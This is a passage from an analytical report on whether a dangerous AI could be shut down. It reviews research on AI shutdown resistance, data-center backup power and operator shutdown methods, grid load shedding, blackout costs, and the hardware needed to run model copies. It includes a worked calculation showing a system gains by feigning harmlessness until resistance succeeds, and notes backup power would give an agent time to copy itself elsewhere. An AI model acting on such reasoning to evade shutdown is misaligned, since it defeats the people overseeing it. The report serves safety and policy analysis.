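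Thorstad objects that this argument treats every goal as equally likely. A person who has learned not to steal does not need a separate lesson about stealing albino snakes, and modern AI models also apply what they learn to new cases. Thorstad seems right that the goals are not equally likely, but that does not establish that models will apply the lesson people intended. Thorstad concludes only that the case for a catastrophic failure needs more evidence.

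A similar exchange has led to partial agreement. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, used decision theory to study an agent with randomly chosen desires, and found that it would be somewhat biased toward the choices people fear but not guaranteed to make them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) replies that no assumption about random desires is needed, since any goal that takes time to achieve suffers if shutdown comes first, but it concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Sienicki and Sienicki add that, to resist, a system that favors staying on must also have some available action that would prevent the shutdown.

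*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu et al., 2026) tested seven current models and found that they usually stopped when told to. However, each failed to stop in at least one scenario, and the failure rate varied with the model and the setting.

### Training an AI to accept shutdown

If resistance follows from the way a goal is written, developers could write the goal differently. Human Progress' essay proposes goals that apply only while the system is running, plus a rule that sets the system's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. But an AI told to produce as much as it can while running will still produce more if it runs longer. A penalty during training also punishes only the resistance that trainers notice, and the model may learn to hide its resistance instead.

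Early research tried to make an agent indifferent to its off switch by adjusting what it gains from each outcome. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result was a robot with no preference between disabling the switch and switching itself off, which is not much use to anyone who needs it to carry out a task.

A newer approach makes the agent neutral about how long it runs. Thornley proposed agents that have preferences only between futures of the same length. Such an agent would try to do well in a short run and well in a long run, but would not prefer the long run to the short one. Thorstad describes how Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained simple agents this way, on small grids where an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays its shutdown. They scored neutrality as

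−Σ Pr(*l*) log<sub>2</sub> Pr(*l*)

where Pr(*l*) is the chance that the agent's run has length *l*. With two possible lengths, an agent that always picks the longer run scores 0 and an agent that picks each half the time scores 1. The trained agents came close to the maximum, and they collected nearly as many coins as possible for whichever length they got.

Thorstad objects that neutrality can make an agent less useful. In one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button, which adds three more steps and puts a second coin within reach. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad calls this loss a "safety tax" and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that resistance to shutdown is a serious danger. An agent collecting coins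 in a grid is also very different from a language model running a company's software.

### Why a system might wait

A system that foresees a shutdown does not have to resist immediately. Suppose an outcome is worth 10 to the system if it can pursue its goal unhindered and 0 if people stop it. Open resistance today has a 5% chance of success, so it is worth 0.5. If the system behaves well instead, there is an 80% chance that people will keep it running until resistance has a 50% chance of success. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 0.5 × 10 = 4, so the better plan is to look harmless until it is hard to stop. In the meantime, people may give it wider access or grow reluctant to lose it.

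*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* applies the same reasoning to training. A model that plans far ahead would behave as its trainers want while they can still modify it, then pursue its own goal. This assumes that the model would try to protect its goal from change. Southan, Ward and Semler dispute that assumption in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, arguing that an agent can be perfectly rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. Their objection is weaker against the claim that an AI would resist shutdown, because shutdown would stop the system from achieving the goal it has now.

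Resisting early can also be the better choice for the system. If the operators plan to replace it next month, its chance of lasting until resistance is easier might be 2% instead of 80%. Waiting is then worth only 0.1, so the system does better by resisting now, while it is still weak and people can probably stop it. A system whose goal ends with today's task also gains nothing from waiting.

A system that accepts shutdown and one that is waiting for a chance to resist it look the same from outside. Future of Life Institute's *Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* makes the related point that a model able to work out that it should evade shutdown could also work out that it should keep this secret. Months of good behavior are therefore weaker evidence that a model will accept shutdown if it can plan this way. Unplugging would be most likely to work early on, when the system has given people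 the least reason to do it.

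## How a data center gets its power and how it is shut down

Engineers design data centers to keep running when the electricity supply fails, so even an AI that never resists shutdown has some protection. The backup equipment responds the same way whether lightning or a government has cut the supply. The effect of cutting the power therefore depends on where in the building's power system someone cuts it.

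### From the transmission line to the server

A large data center usually takes its electricity from a high-voltage transmission line. Transformers lower the voltage in stages, from 100 kilovolts or more to a few hundred volts. Switchgear, a set of heavy switches and circuit breakers, connects the building either to the grid or to its own generators. The electricity then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), which usually contains batteries, and then distribution units that divide it among racks of servers.

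| Point in the chain | Who can open the circuit | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission line | The utility, by remote control or through automatic protection | A second line may carry the load; otherwise the UPS takes over |
| Substation and transformers | The utility on its side, the site's owner on the other | The UPS takes over and the generators start |
| Switchgear | Site staff or automatic controls | Opening only the grid breaker starts the generators; opening the generator breakers too leaves the batteries |
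| UPS output | Site staff | The equipment it feeds stops, unless a second UPS feeds the same servers |
| Distribution unit | Site staff, sometimes a tenant | A row or a rack stops, again unless it has a second supply |
| Server | The operator by remote command, or a technician by hand | One machine stops |

Cutting the power upstream of the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) activates the backup equipment, and this is the only kind of cut a utility controls. To stop the machines, the power has to be cut downstream of the UPS. That is more certain to work, but it takes many more cuts.

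The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the reliability standards for the continent's grid. NERC's *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes three kinds of uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A centralized unit typically supplies 2 to 5 megawatts from a bank of batteries. A decentralized design uses much smaller units of 3 to 4 kilowatts mounted in the server racks. A rotary UPS stores energy in a spinning flywheel, and a clutch connects it to a diesel engine that must start before the flywheel runs down.

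A site that draws 100 MW, about as much as 80,000 American homes, would need 20 to 50 centralized units or at least 25,000 rack-mounted ones. Anyone who wants to cut power to all the servers has to deal with every unit.

### How long backup power lasts

UPS batteries only have to last until the generators take over, and they can typically run the full load for five to fifteen minutes. Diesel generators usually start in about ten seconds and power the building within a minute or so. Many sites store enough fuel for one or two days. An operator can make the batteries and fuel last longer by switching off less important machines.

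Running a 100 MW site on batteries for five minutes takes

100 MW × 5/60 hours ≈ 8.3 megawatt-hours (MWh)

and running it on generators for 48 hours takes

100 MW × 48 hours = 4,800 MWh.

A liter of diesel contains about 10 kilowatt-hours of energy, and a large generator turns roughly 40% of that, about 4 kilowatt-hours, into electricity. Over 48 hours, the site's generators burn 1.2 million liters (about 317,000 gallons), or around 35 road tankers of fuel. Once the tanks run dry, the site needs another tanker about every 80 minutes.

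If officials cut the grid supply and stopped the fuel trucks, such a site would shut down, but it might take two days. An agent that can copy itself to another building would have plenty of time to do so.

Not every site has this protection. Training can resume from a saved file after an interruption, so a developer may decide that full backup is not worth the cost. Microsoft, for example, designed its AI data center in Atlanta without UPS or on-site generators for the AI chips. Cryptocurrency miners also have no backup generation or UPS, according to slides from CIGRE USNC (2025), the US branch of an association of power engineers. Cutting the grid connection would immediately stop the computers at such a site. Responders would need to know in advance whether a site's computers have backup power.

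### Three times Virginia's data centers left the grid

Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, reports that data centers in Loudoun County, in Northern Virginia, have a peak demand of about 4,250 MW. Wharton works for PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states. The slides include preliminary findings from Dominion Energy, the local utility. Three times between July 2024 and July 2026, large groups of data centers in Dominion's territory suddenly switched to backup power.

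The first event began at about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, when a lightning arrestor, a device that protects equipment from surges, failed on a 230 kV line and caused a short circuit. Many short circuits on overhead lines are temporary, so breakers automatically try to reconnect the line. This one was permanent, and the attempts to reconnect produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds and cut the local voltage to 25–40% of normal.

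Those dips were too long for the servers to withstand on their own. Data centers follow an industry guideline called the ITIC curve (Bauer, 2025, *Data Center Event*, a NERC presentation), under which computer equipment should survive a complete loss of voltage for about 20 milliseconds. The UPS has to supply power during any longer loss.

A battery UPS normally returns its load to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some data centers also count disturbances, and in a typical setting, three within a minute make the site switch to backup and stay there until a person switches it back. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and about 1,260 MW then left the grid for hours. In all, about 1,500 MW left, and the utility's equipment disconnected none of it. Bauer's slides show that this load was spread across about 60 connection points at 25 to 30 substations. The load at each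 point fell by 2 to 85 MW.

Estimates of the size of the second event, on February 17, 2025, differ. NERC's chief engineer, Mark Lauby, put it at 1,800 MW, according to Energy Connects' *Data Centers Pose Threat to Electric Grids, US Regulator Says*. The slides *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* give the same figure and attribute the event to uncoordinated protection settings inside dozens of data centers. *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event*, on PJM's news site, PJM Inside Lines, gives a figure of about 1,500 MW.

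The third event was more than twice as large. At 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, a wire pulled out of its metal sleeve on another 230 kV line, apparently because badly tightened bolts had made the sleeve overheat. The breakers again tried to reconnect the line. Twenty-four seconds after the line first disconnected, 2,970 MW of data center load switched to backup. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to leave the grid about a minute later.

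Those two drops add up to 4,069 MW, but Dominion measured a net fall of 3,869 MW and PJM about 3,800 MW. Some load may have returned between the two drops. Dominion lost 22% of its demand in under two minutes, by its own figures. The data centers switched back within half an hour.

### What a sudden drop in demand does to the grid

Generators on a grid turn in step, and their speed sets the frequency of the current, which is 60 hertz in North America. When demand suddenly falls, the turbines briefly supply more energy than customers are using, which speeds up the generators and raises the frequency. The frequency reached 60.047 hertz in July 2024 and 60.092 hertz in July 2026.

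Voltage rises for a different reason. Some voltage is lost as current flows through lines and transformers, and utilities compensate with devices called capacitor banks. If the current suddenly falls, less voltage is lost, but the capacitors keep raising the voltage. In July 2026, some capacitor banks disconnected automatically, and within three and a half minutes of the first drop, operators at Dominion had connected two reactors, which lower voltage. PJM reduced the output of power plants and brought the imbalance back within its limit in nine minutes, compared with the 30 that the standard allows.

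The grid coped well each time. But the second wave in 2026 shows that disconnecting one group of data centers can cause others to disconnect too, and those others switch to backup power and keep running. Rice, in *Utility Perspective of Large Digital Loads*, an abstract about Dominion's experience, says that operators had to correct the voltage spikes by hand. A utility that wanted to disconnect several large sites would do better to prepare the voltage controls first and remove the sites in stages.

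Dominion also found that one data center fed current back into the damaged line during the 2026 event. A utility crew therefore cannot assume a line is dead just because the utility has opened its own end.

The events are good evidence that backup systems can take over thousands of megawatts without warning or human help. They do not show how long the sites could have run on backup power, because the grid was available again almost immediately. Grid measurements also cannot show whether every server stayed on. The CIGRE USNC slides list three similar events in Ireland, the largest of 321 MW, and a drop of about 1,500 MW in Texas.

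### New rules for data centers on the grid

Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs PJM's operating committee, said the data centers in the 2026 event were "disconnecting too early". Existing reliability standards do not apply to data centers as such, so regulators have been writing new ones.

NERC first issued recommendations. *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), a NERC alert of May 4, listed seven actions for utilities and grid operators but set no penalties for ignoring them. An earlier alert had found that these companies generally lacked adequate procedures for data centers. Under the first action, grid planners are to find out each site's UPS settings, on-site generation and reconnection timing, and whether it trains AI models, runs them or does something else. Under the seventh, grid operators are to set up direct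 communication with data centers and send them instructions when needed to prevent an emergency.

On July 16, six days before the largest Virginia event, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees NERC, ordered it to file enforceable standards by December 31 (*Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)*, 2026). The drafts that NERC (2026) released for comment cover connection studies, operating data, communications and the coordination of protective equipment. Walton (2026) reports in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that they passed a final ballot by mid-October. The drafts apply to sites of at least 50 MW connected at 100 kV or more. In May NERC had been considering a lower threshold of 20 MW and 60 kV.

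These first standards do not specify what voltage dips a data center must tolerate. NERC expects to add that in 2027, but on November 16 PJM asked FERC to approve its own "ride-through" requirements, which would keep large sites connected during brief disturbances. The requirements would take effect on January 16, 2027, and existing sites would have at least a year to comply (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability*, 2026). PJM already serves about 10,000 MW of such load and forecasts up to 30,000 MW more by 2030. NERC also submitted a proposal in November (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

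None of this would make a data center much easier to unplug. Ride-through rules would keep a site on the grid through a dip of a fraction of a second, but its generators would still start in a long outage. The communication and data requirements could help more, because a grid operator would know whom to call, what backup the site had and whether it ran AI. But these requirements are meant to keep the grid stable, and the data center's operator would still have to cooperate or face a legal order.

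### How an operator shuts a site down

An operator can turn off its own site in several ways. The times below are rough because they depend on the building and on how well staff have rehearsed.

| Method | Time | Main risks | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orderly software shutdown | Seconds to stop a model; minutes to hours for a whole site | The commands may fail if the control software is faulty or compromised | Everything on storage, including work saved on the way down |
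| Emergency power-off | A second or so for one room | Damaged files; drives and power supplies that fail on restart | Files already on storage |
| Opening breakers and stopping generators | Minutes for a small site; possibly hours for a campus | The same damage, plus electrical danger to workers | Files already on storage |
| Stopping the cooling | Under a minute to tens of minutes | Overheated chips, drives and power equipment | Usually the files on storage |

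Operators normally choose an orderly shutdown. Software stops accepting new requests, saves unfinished work, closes files and turns the servers off in sequence. Power demand falls gradually, which avoids the voltage problem seen in Virginia. If the aim is only to stop the AI, staff can end its processes and leave the rest of the building running.

An emergency power-off is a button or similar control that cuts all power to a computer room, including power from the UPS. It exists mainly for fires and electrical accidents, so that firefighters do not face live equipment. It is the closest thing a data center has to a plug, but it usually covers one room, not a campus. Some operators omit it where the electrical code allows, because an accidental press shuts down everything in the room.

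Without such a button, staff have to open the breakers in the right order. If they open the grid breaker first, the controls treat it as a power failure and start the generators, of which a 100 MW site might have 40 or more. Staff first have to disable the automatic start and stop any generators already running, and then open the breakers between the UPS and the servers. Many servers have two power supplies on separate circuits, so staff have to open the breakers on both circuits.

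Opening breakers by hand is slow, but unlike a software shutdown, operators can usually do it even if an AI has locked them out of their computers. It is of little use if nobody on the night shift knows which breakers to open.

Loss of cooling also stops servers, though more gradually. A rack of recent AI chips can draw about 120 kilowatts, nearly all of which turns into heat. If the pumps stop while the chips keep working, 100 liters of water left to absorb the heat would warm by about 17°C every minute. The chips slow down as they get hotter and then switch themselves off, which normally prevents permanent damage. Racks that draw less power and have more air around them take longer to overheat. To prevent overheating in a power cut, operators put pumps and fans on backup power too.

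Suddenly cutting the power leaves the saved weights intact, but a training run loses the work done since its last checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model that the software saves at regular intervals. With hourly checkpoints, the run loses at most an hour of work. The cut also erases the chips' working memory, which may matter more to investigators because it could hold the only record of what an agent was doing when it stopped.

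### Data centers with their own power plants

Most large data centers still get their normal supply from the grid, but a growing number generate their own electricity, often because a new grid connection can take years. In 2024 xAI, the company behind the Grok models, used truck-mounted gas turbines at its Memphis data center while it waited for more grid power. NERC's May 2026 alert calls locating data centers beside power plants "one significant way" in which they now interact with the grid, but it gives no count of such sites.

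A utility's options depend on how the site is connected. If a data center and its power plant are both connected to the grid, the utility can cut that connection, but the plant may keep the data center running. This is difficult because the plant must match its output to the servers' demand from second to second, with no grid to absorb the difference. Demand from AI training can swing sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. A site designed to run alone uses batteries and fast controls to handle these swings, but a site without that design may shut down within seconds.

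An electric utility can't cut power to a data center that has no grid connection. Responders would have to go to the operator of the plant that powers it or interrupt something the plant needs, starting with fuel.

Gas is the easiest fuel to interrupt. A 100 MW plant with an efficiency of 40% burns about 25,000 cubic meters an hour, far too much for ordinary on-site tanks to supply for long. Closing the pipeline valve would stop the plant soon after the gas left in the pipe ran out, unless it could also burn diesel or had liquefied gas in storage. However, the same valve might serve other customers. Cutting off fuel would be useless against a nuclear plant, which refuels only every 18 to 24 months, but its operators can stop the reactor within seconds.

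Cutting off a data center's water gives responders less control than cutting its power. Removing 100 MW of heat by evaporation alone takes roughly 150,000 liters of water an hour, so a site that cools this way would soon have trouble if the supply stopped. But many newer AI data centers circulate the same liquid in a closed loop and need little fresh water.

All these sites also need technicians to replace failed pumps, service engines and accept fuel deliveries. Without staff, a site might run for days or weeks before an unrepaired fault shut it down. That dependence would matter in a long confrontation with an AI, but it would be little help in the first hour, when responders would most want the machines to stop.

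## Cutting power to a region and what blackouts cost

Switching off a data center requires its address and, in practice, the help of the people who run it. Officials might consider blacking out a whole area if they lacked one or both. For example, investigators might have traced an AI's traffic to a city but not to a building, or they might know the buildings but the owners might refuse to cut the power. An AI running on many small machines in offices and homes would be even harder to isolate.

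### How operators choose whom to disconnect

Grid operators already cut off customers on purpose when demand exceeds supply, a practice called load shedding. A shortage slows the generators and lowers the grid's frequency. If the frequency falls too far, power plants disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid.

The grid operator works out how many megawatts it needs to shed and gives each utility a share. Utilities then open breakers on feeders, the medium-voltage lines that run from a substation to a neighborhood. One feeder typically supplies several hundred to a few thousand homes and businesses. After an hour or less, the utility reconnects those customers and cuts off others, so nobody is without power for long. If the grid's frequency drops too fast for people to respond, relays disconnect customers automatically. In Texas, the first group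 of relays disconnects about 5% of demand at 59.3 hertz.

Opening a feeder cuts off everyone on it. Utilities therefore keep lists of feeders that supply critical customers, such as hospitals, police stations and water plants, and leave them on, so everyone else on those feeders keeps power too. Many smart meters can disconnect a single home, but utilities installed that switch mainly for unpaid bills and changes of tenant, and larger customers often don't have one. Big data centers are easier to single out because they have their own connections to high-voltage lines. Under a 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, new customers of 75 MW or more must have equipment that lets the utility cut them off during load shedding.

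Utilities' lists of critical customers can be wrong. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, utilities cut power to gas wells and processing plants whose owners had never registered them as critical, which reduced the gas supply to power plants and worsened the electricity shortage. Some utilities had also reserved so many feeders for critical customers and automatic relays that they could not rotate the outages, so the same neighborhoods stayed dark for days. In a blackout aimed at an AI, utilities would depend on the same lists and would probably have less time to check them.

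### The 2026 orders on backup power

In 2026 the US Department of Energy repeatedly authorized grid operators to switch data centers to their own generators during a shortage, leaving more grid electricity for everyone else. The department used an emergency authority from a 1935 law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* describes that authority as broad enough to require almost any temporary change to how the electricity system runs.

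PJM received such an order on January 26, during a severe winter storm. It expired on January 31, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Another took effect late on June 30, and the department extended it on July 3. The extension, *PJM Interconnection, L.L.C. Order No. 202-26-33A Regarding Backup Generation Resources* (2026), records that conditions on the evening of July 2 had "nearly compelled" PJM to use the June 30 order. The department issued a further order on July 14.

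The October order ran from October 13 through 16 (Department of Energy, *Energy Secretary Secures Mid-Atlantic Grid Ahead of Anticipated Stressed System Conditions*, 2026). The weather that week was warm but not extreme. However, plants with about 61,000 MW of capacity were out of service, most of them for planned work, which left PJM with 66% of its generating capacity. In *Providing Reliable Electricity in a New Reality* (2026), Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, counted this as PJM's ninth such order of the year and said PJM had not yet used the authority.

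According to the Department of Energy, other regions received similar orders, including one on July 26 for a grid operator serving 17 states. The American Public Power Association (2026) reported that backup generators did run in Florida in February, when the department issued three emergency orders during a cold spell.

PJM's *Notice Regarding Behind the Meter Emergency Procedure* (2026) sets out the procedure. PJM first brings all available power plants into use and calls on customers who have agreed to use less power in exchange for payment. If that is not enough, it tells the companies that own the transmission lines how much relief it needs. Those companies work with local utilities, whose account representatives contact the data centers. PJM does not warn that it may have to cut off ordinary customers until after those efforts. The July order exempts backup generators that serve hospitals,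 emergency call centers, water plants, air traffic control and gas facilities, among others.

These orders relieve the grid without stopping any computers. The May order had data centers rely on their own generators, though a reader could assume otherwise from the title of E&E News' article about it, *DOE allows PJM to curtail data center power to prevent blackouts*. An AI in one of those buildings would keep running. To stop it, the department would have to forbid the use of the generators that these orders require data centers to run. The department estimates that the country has more than 35 gigawatts (GW) of unused backup generation, about eight times the peak demand of Loudoun County's data centers, though not all of it is at data centers.

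The procedure could still help responders. It establishes who contacts each site, and if PJM used it, the company would have to give the department a list of the generators involved by the next day.

The department's emergency power also has limits. A federal appeals court vacated one of its orders to keep a Michigan coal plant open, ruling that the department had exceeded its authority. In November, Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that the department had issued a seventh order for the plant anyway.

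### The rejected plan to cut data centers first

PJM also proposed cutting power to some new data centers first. On August 13, 2026, it asked FERC to approve a service for large new customers that had not brought enough new generating capacity to cover their demand. In a shortage, utilities would have reduced the uncovered part of that demand before calling on existing customers who are paid to cut back, according to Power Magazine's *PJM Widens Response to Data Center Load as Capacity Shortfalls Deepen*. The American Public Power Association said utilities could "reduce or transfer" the demand, so some sites might have switched to another supply and kept running.

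FERC rejected most of the plan on October 9, finding that it intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). Marcellus Drilling News' *Strike Two* (2026) reports that two small pieces survived. The decision left the question largely to the states, according to SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026). In November PJM instead proposed a single one-year review of requests from large customers and new power plants to connect to the grid (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

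The case was about how to share out a power shortage, and nobody asked FERC to consider a dangerous AI. But under the plan, utilities would have practiced reducing power to one class of data centers across PJM's territory. Without it, practice will depend more on each state and utility.

### What four blackouts cost

Blackouts show what a regional cut might do to everyone else. The table covers three unplanned emergencies and one deliberate program.

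| Event | Who lost power | Restoration | Economic loss | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and Canada, August 2003 | About 50 million people | Up to four days in parts of the US; rotating cuts in Ontario for over a week | $4–10 billion in the US | About 90 above normal in New York City |
| Texas, February 2021 | 69% of surveyed residents | Average outage of 42 hours among those affected | $80–130 billion, including storm damage | 246 by the official count; about 700 by a statistical estimate |
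| Spain and Portugal, April 2025 | Nearly all of both mainlands | About 12 hours for Portugal's main grid and 16 for Spain's | €0.4–1.6 billion in Spain | At least seven in Spain, according to press reports |
| California wildfire shutoff, October 2019 | More than two million people | Up to about three days | About $2.5 billion | One suspected case, which an autopsy attributed to heart disease |

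Estimates of the 2003 blackout's cost come from quite different methods. Anderson Economic Group added up lost earnings, spoiled goods and the costs to utilities and governments, and got $4.5–8.2 billion. ICF Consulting multiplied the electricity that customers did not receive by 80 to 120 times its retail price, and got $7–10 billion. The ranges overlap, which is some reassurance that the order of magnitude is right.

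At first, officials linked only a handful of deaths to the 2003 blackout. *Lights Out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in New York City during the outage with the number expected for that season and weather, based on records from 1987 to 2005. Deaths from disease rose by 25% and accidental deaths by 122%, for a total of about 90 extra deaths. The accident figure is very uncertain (95% confidence interval: 28% to 287%). Deaths did not dip in the following weeks, so the blackout did not just hasten deaths that were a few days away.

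In Texas, the harm caused by the blackout is hard to separate from the harm caused by the storm. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas cited early estimates of $80–130 billion in direct and indirect losses, while the US weather agency NOAA put direct losses across all affected states at about $24 billion. Both figures include damage that the cold would have caused even if the power had stayed on. The state counted 246 deaths by reviewing individual records. BuzzFeed News estimated about 700, with a range of 426 to 978, by comparing all deaths in the state with the number expected. Case reviews tend to miss people who died because their heart or lung disease worsened in a cold house. Statistical estimates include those deaths, but also some unrelated to the power supply.

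The blackout in Spain and Portugal was short and came in mild weather. CaixaBank's economists used card spending to estimate that Spain lost about €400 million, after allowing for the many missed purchases that people made later. The main Spanish employers' association estimated €1.6 billion. Deaths from such a short blackout are hard to measure. About 1,200 people die in Spain on an ordinary day, and chance commonly moves that number by about 35. A blackout would have to kill roughly 70 people in a day to stand out clearly in the national total.

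California's program is the closest of the four to a planned cut. Pacific Gas and Electric, the utility for much of northern California, turned off lines in October 2019 to keep them from starting fires in high winds. It had days to prepare, but its website crashed and it failed to warn thousands of customers. Crews had to inspect the lines before restoring power. Michael Wara of Stanford University produced the $2.5 billion estimate using a calculator based on customer surveys about outages of less than a day, which makes it less reliable for longer ones. His estimate works out to over $1,000 per person, compared with roughly $100 to $250 for the 2003 blackout in the United States. The difference probably reflects the estimation methods as much as the outages themselves.

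### The value of lost load

Planners often estimate the cost of an outage from the value of lost load, which is the average cost to customers of each megawatt-hour they want but do not receive. Economists find it by asking customers what they would pay to avoid an outage, or by dividing the value of what people produce by the electricity they use to produce it. The cost of an outage is then

cost = power cut × duration × value of lost load.

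Cutting off 1 GW of ordinary demand for 24 hours withholds 24,000 MWh. The grid operator for much of the central United States uses a value of $10,000 per MWh, which puts the cost at $240 million. Texas regulators adopted a value of $35,000 per MWh in 2024, which would put it at $840 million.

A blackout intended to stop an AI has to outlast the backup generators. Suppose the suspect servers draw 100 MW somewhere in an area that uses 5,000 MW, and they have fuel for 48 hours. The other customers lose

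4,900 MW × 48 hours = 235,200 MWh,

which costs about $2.35 billion at the lower value. That may be a small price for preventing a catastrophe. But if there is only a one-in-ten chance that the servers are in the area, officials would on average have to impose ten such blackouts, at a cost of $23.5 billion, to hit the servers once.

The formula assigns the same cost to every hour of a blackout. The first hour may only interrupt work, but by the second day food has spoiled, phones are dead and pipes may have frozen. The formula also applies one average to everyone, so a megawatt-hour that runs home oxygen machines counts the same as one that heats swimming pools.

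The formula mostly leaves out deaths too. US transport planners value preventing one death at about $13 million, which would add $1.2 billion for the 90 deaths in New York City from the 2003 blackout. The formula can also miss losses far from the blackout. The Texas outage shut Samsung's chip factory in Austin for weeks during a worldwide chip shortage and cost the company roughly $300 million.

### Restarting a dead grid

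After ordinary load shedding, the utility can close the breakers again because the rest of the grid is still running. If a whole region loses power, operators may need a black start, which means restarting power plants without electricity from the grid.

Most large power plants need electricity for pumps, fans and controls before they can generate any. After a blackout, operators begin with plants that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric dams or gas turbines with batteries or diesel engines. They send power from these along selected lines to larger plants, adding customers in small blocks as each plant comes up. Adding too many at once lowers the frequency and can make the restarted section collapse, while adding too few can leave lines so lightly loaded that the voltage rises too high. Refrigerators, heaters and air conditioners that have been off for hours tend to switch on together,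 so a reconnected neighborhood can draw far more power than usual. Finally, operators match the timing of the separate sections and join them.

Restarting a grid is much easier with help from neighboring grids. Spain restarted in 2025 with power from France and Morocco as well as its own dams. Portugal relied at first on two plants of its own, which needed several attempts. In the 2021 freeze, Texas operators cut power to some customers about four and a half minutes before more power plants would have started disconnecting automatically. Most of the state's black-start plants had some kind of failure during the storm, so a full collapse might have lasted weeks.

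Restarting the grid also returns power to the AI's servers. Crews would have to find and isolate those servers before reconnecting the area, or the blackout would only have paused them.

### Who loses power first

When a region's power is cut to stop a data center, one or two days of diesel can keep it running after nearby homes have lost electricity, phone service and water. Homes lose electricity immediately. Mobile phone towers typically have batteries for a few hours, and water systems may lose pressure within hours if their pumps have no generators, as happened in Cleveland in 2003.

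Hospitals have generators too, but they still need water. In the University of Houston survey behind the Texas outage figures, 49% of residents lost running water, for an average of 52 hours. One Austin hospital lost water pressure and moved some patients. Hospitals and data centers would also compete for diesel in a long blackout. If officials stopped all fuel deliveries to shut down the data centers, they would endanger the hospitals.

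The blackout would also slow the search, because investigators rely on phones, traffic lights and office computers. Meanwhile, the AI's building might be one of the few that still had power.

### Cutting only the data centers

Defenders of unplugging can answer that a utility could cut power to a large data center without blacking out the region, because the data center normally has its own substation or line. In the July 2024 event in Virginia, the data centers that disconnected from the grid had about 60 connection points in total. A utility with a list of those points could disconnect them one by one and keep the power on in nearby homes and hospitals.

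New grid rules could make this easier. JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads* describes several kinds of grid service for data centers beside power plants. Two of them require separate metering and automatic equipment that limits how much power the site can take from the grid. A utility could use the meter to check that the site had stopped drawing power from the grid, but it would still have to keep the neighboring plant from supplying the site.

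This answer is persuasive for large sites. Other customers would lose almost no electricity, and most of the losses would fall on the data centers' owners and the people who use their services. Sites with backup generators would keep running for a while, but responders could block fuel deliveries to those sites alone.

Cutting power to a single site works less well for small installations. A server room in an office tower usually shares a feeder with shops and apartments, and household devices share lines with the rest of the neighborhood. A regional blackout would therefore add the most to what responders can shut down when the AI is running on small, scattered machines, which they could not cut off without also cutting off everyone nearby.

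## Copies of an AI and the search for the hardware running them

Whether a dangerous AI could run on small, scattered machines depends on how much hardware each copy needs. Critics of unplugging often say there is no single plug, because copies can run in many places at once.

This is true of commercial models that also run on other companies' clouds. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware, notes that the developer may lack operational control over the chips in those clouds. Still, each company knows where its own servers are.

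Public or stolen weights are harder to track because nobody has a full list of the machines running them. Some of those machines could be servers that were hijacked without their owners noticing.

### What one copy needs

Engineers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, the individual numbers in its weights. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up

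1 trillion × 1 byte = 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB).

For the model to run quickly, its weights have to fit in the fast memory attached to AI chips. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 GB of this memory, so a 1,000 GB model needs eight chips (8 × 141 = 1,128 GB), the number in a standard AI server. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits halves the file to 500 GB, which fits on four chips, but the rounding usually reduces quality somewhat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and can shrink little or no further. Using much less hardware would therefore mostly require a model with fewer parameters.

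Speed depends on memory too. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the machine has to read weights from memory for each one. For a single task,

tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ weights read per token.

Many very large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has a trillion parameters but uses about 32 billion for each token, which take up 16 GB at 4 bits per parameter. A home computer that keeps the weights on a fast drive can read about 7 GB per second, so it produces at most 0.44 tokens per second. An agent whose job takes a million tokens would need 26 days at that rate, compared with under six hours at 50 tokens per second, a speed an AI server can easily reach.

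An AI server can also work on many tasks at once, because it can read each weight once and apply it to all of them. Eight H200s have 128 GB left after loading the 8-bit model. The table assumes that each agent's working data takes 5 GB, so the server can run about 25 agents from one set of weights. The speeds in the table are rough.

| Hardware | What fits | Speed per task | How many at once |
|---|---|---|---|
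| Phone with 8–16 GB of memory | About 4 billion parameters at 4 bits | 10–30 tokens per second | One small agent |
| Home computer with a 24 GB graphics card | About 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 30–60 tokens per second | One or a few mid-sized agents |
| One server with 768 GB of ordinary memory | A trillion parameters at 4 bits | 10–20 tokens per second | One or a few large agents |
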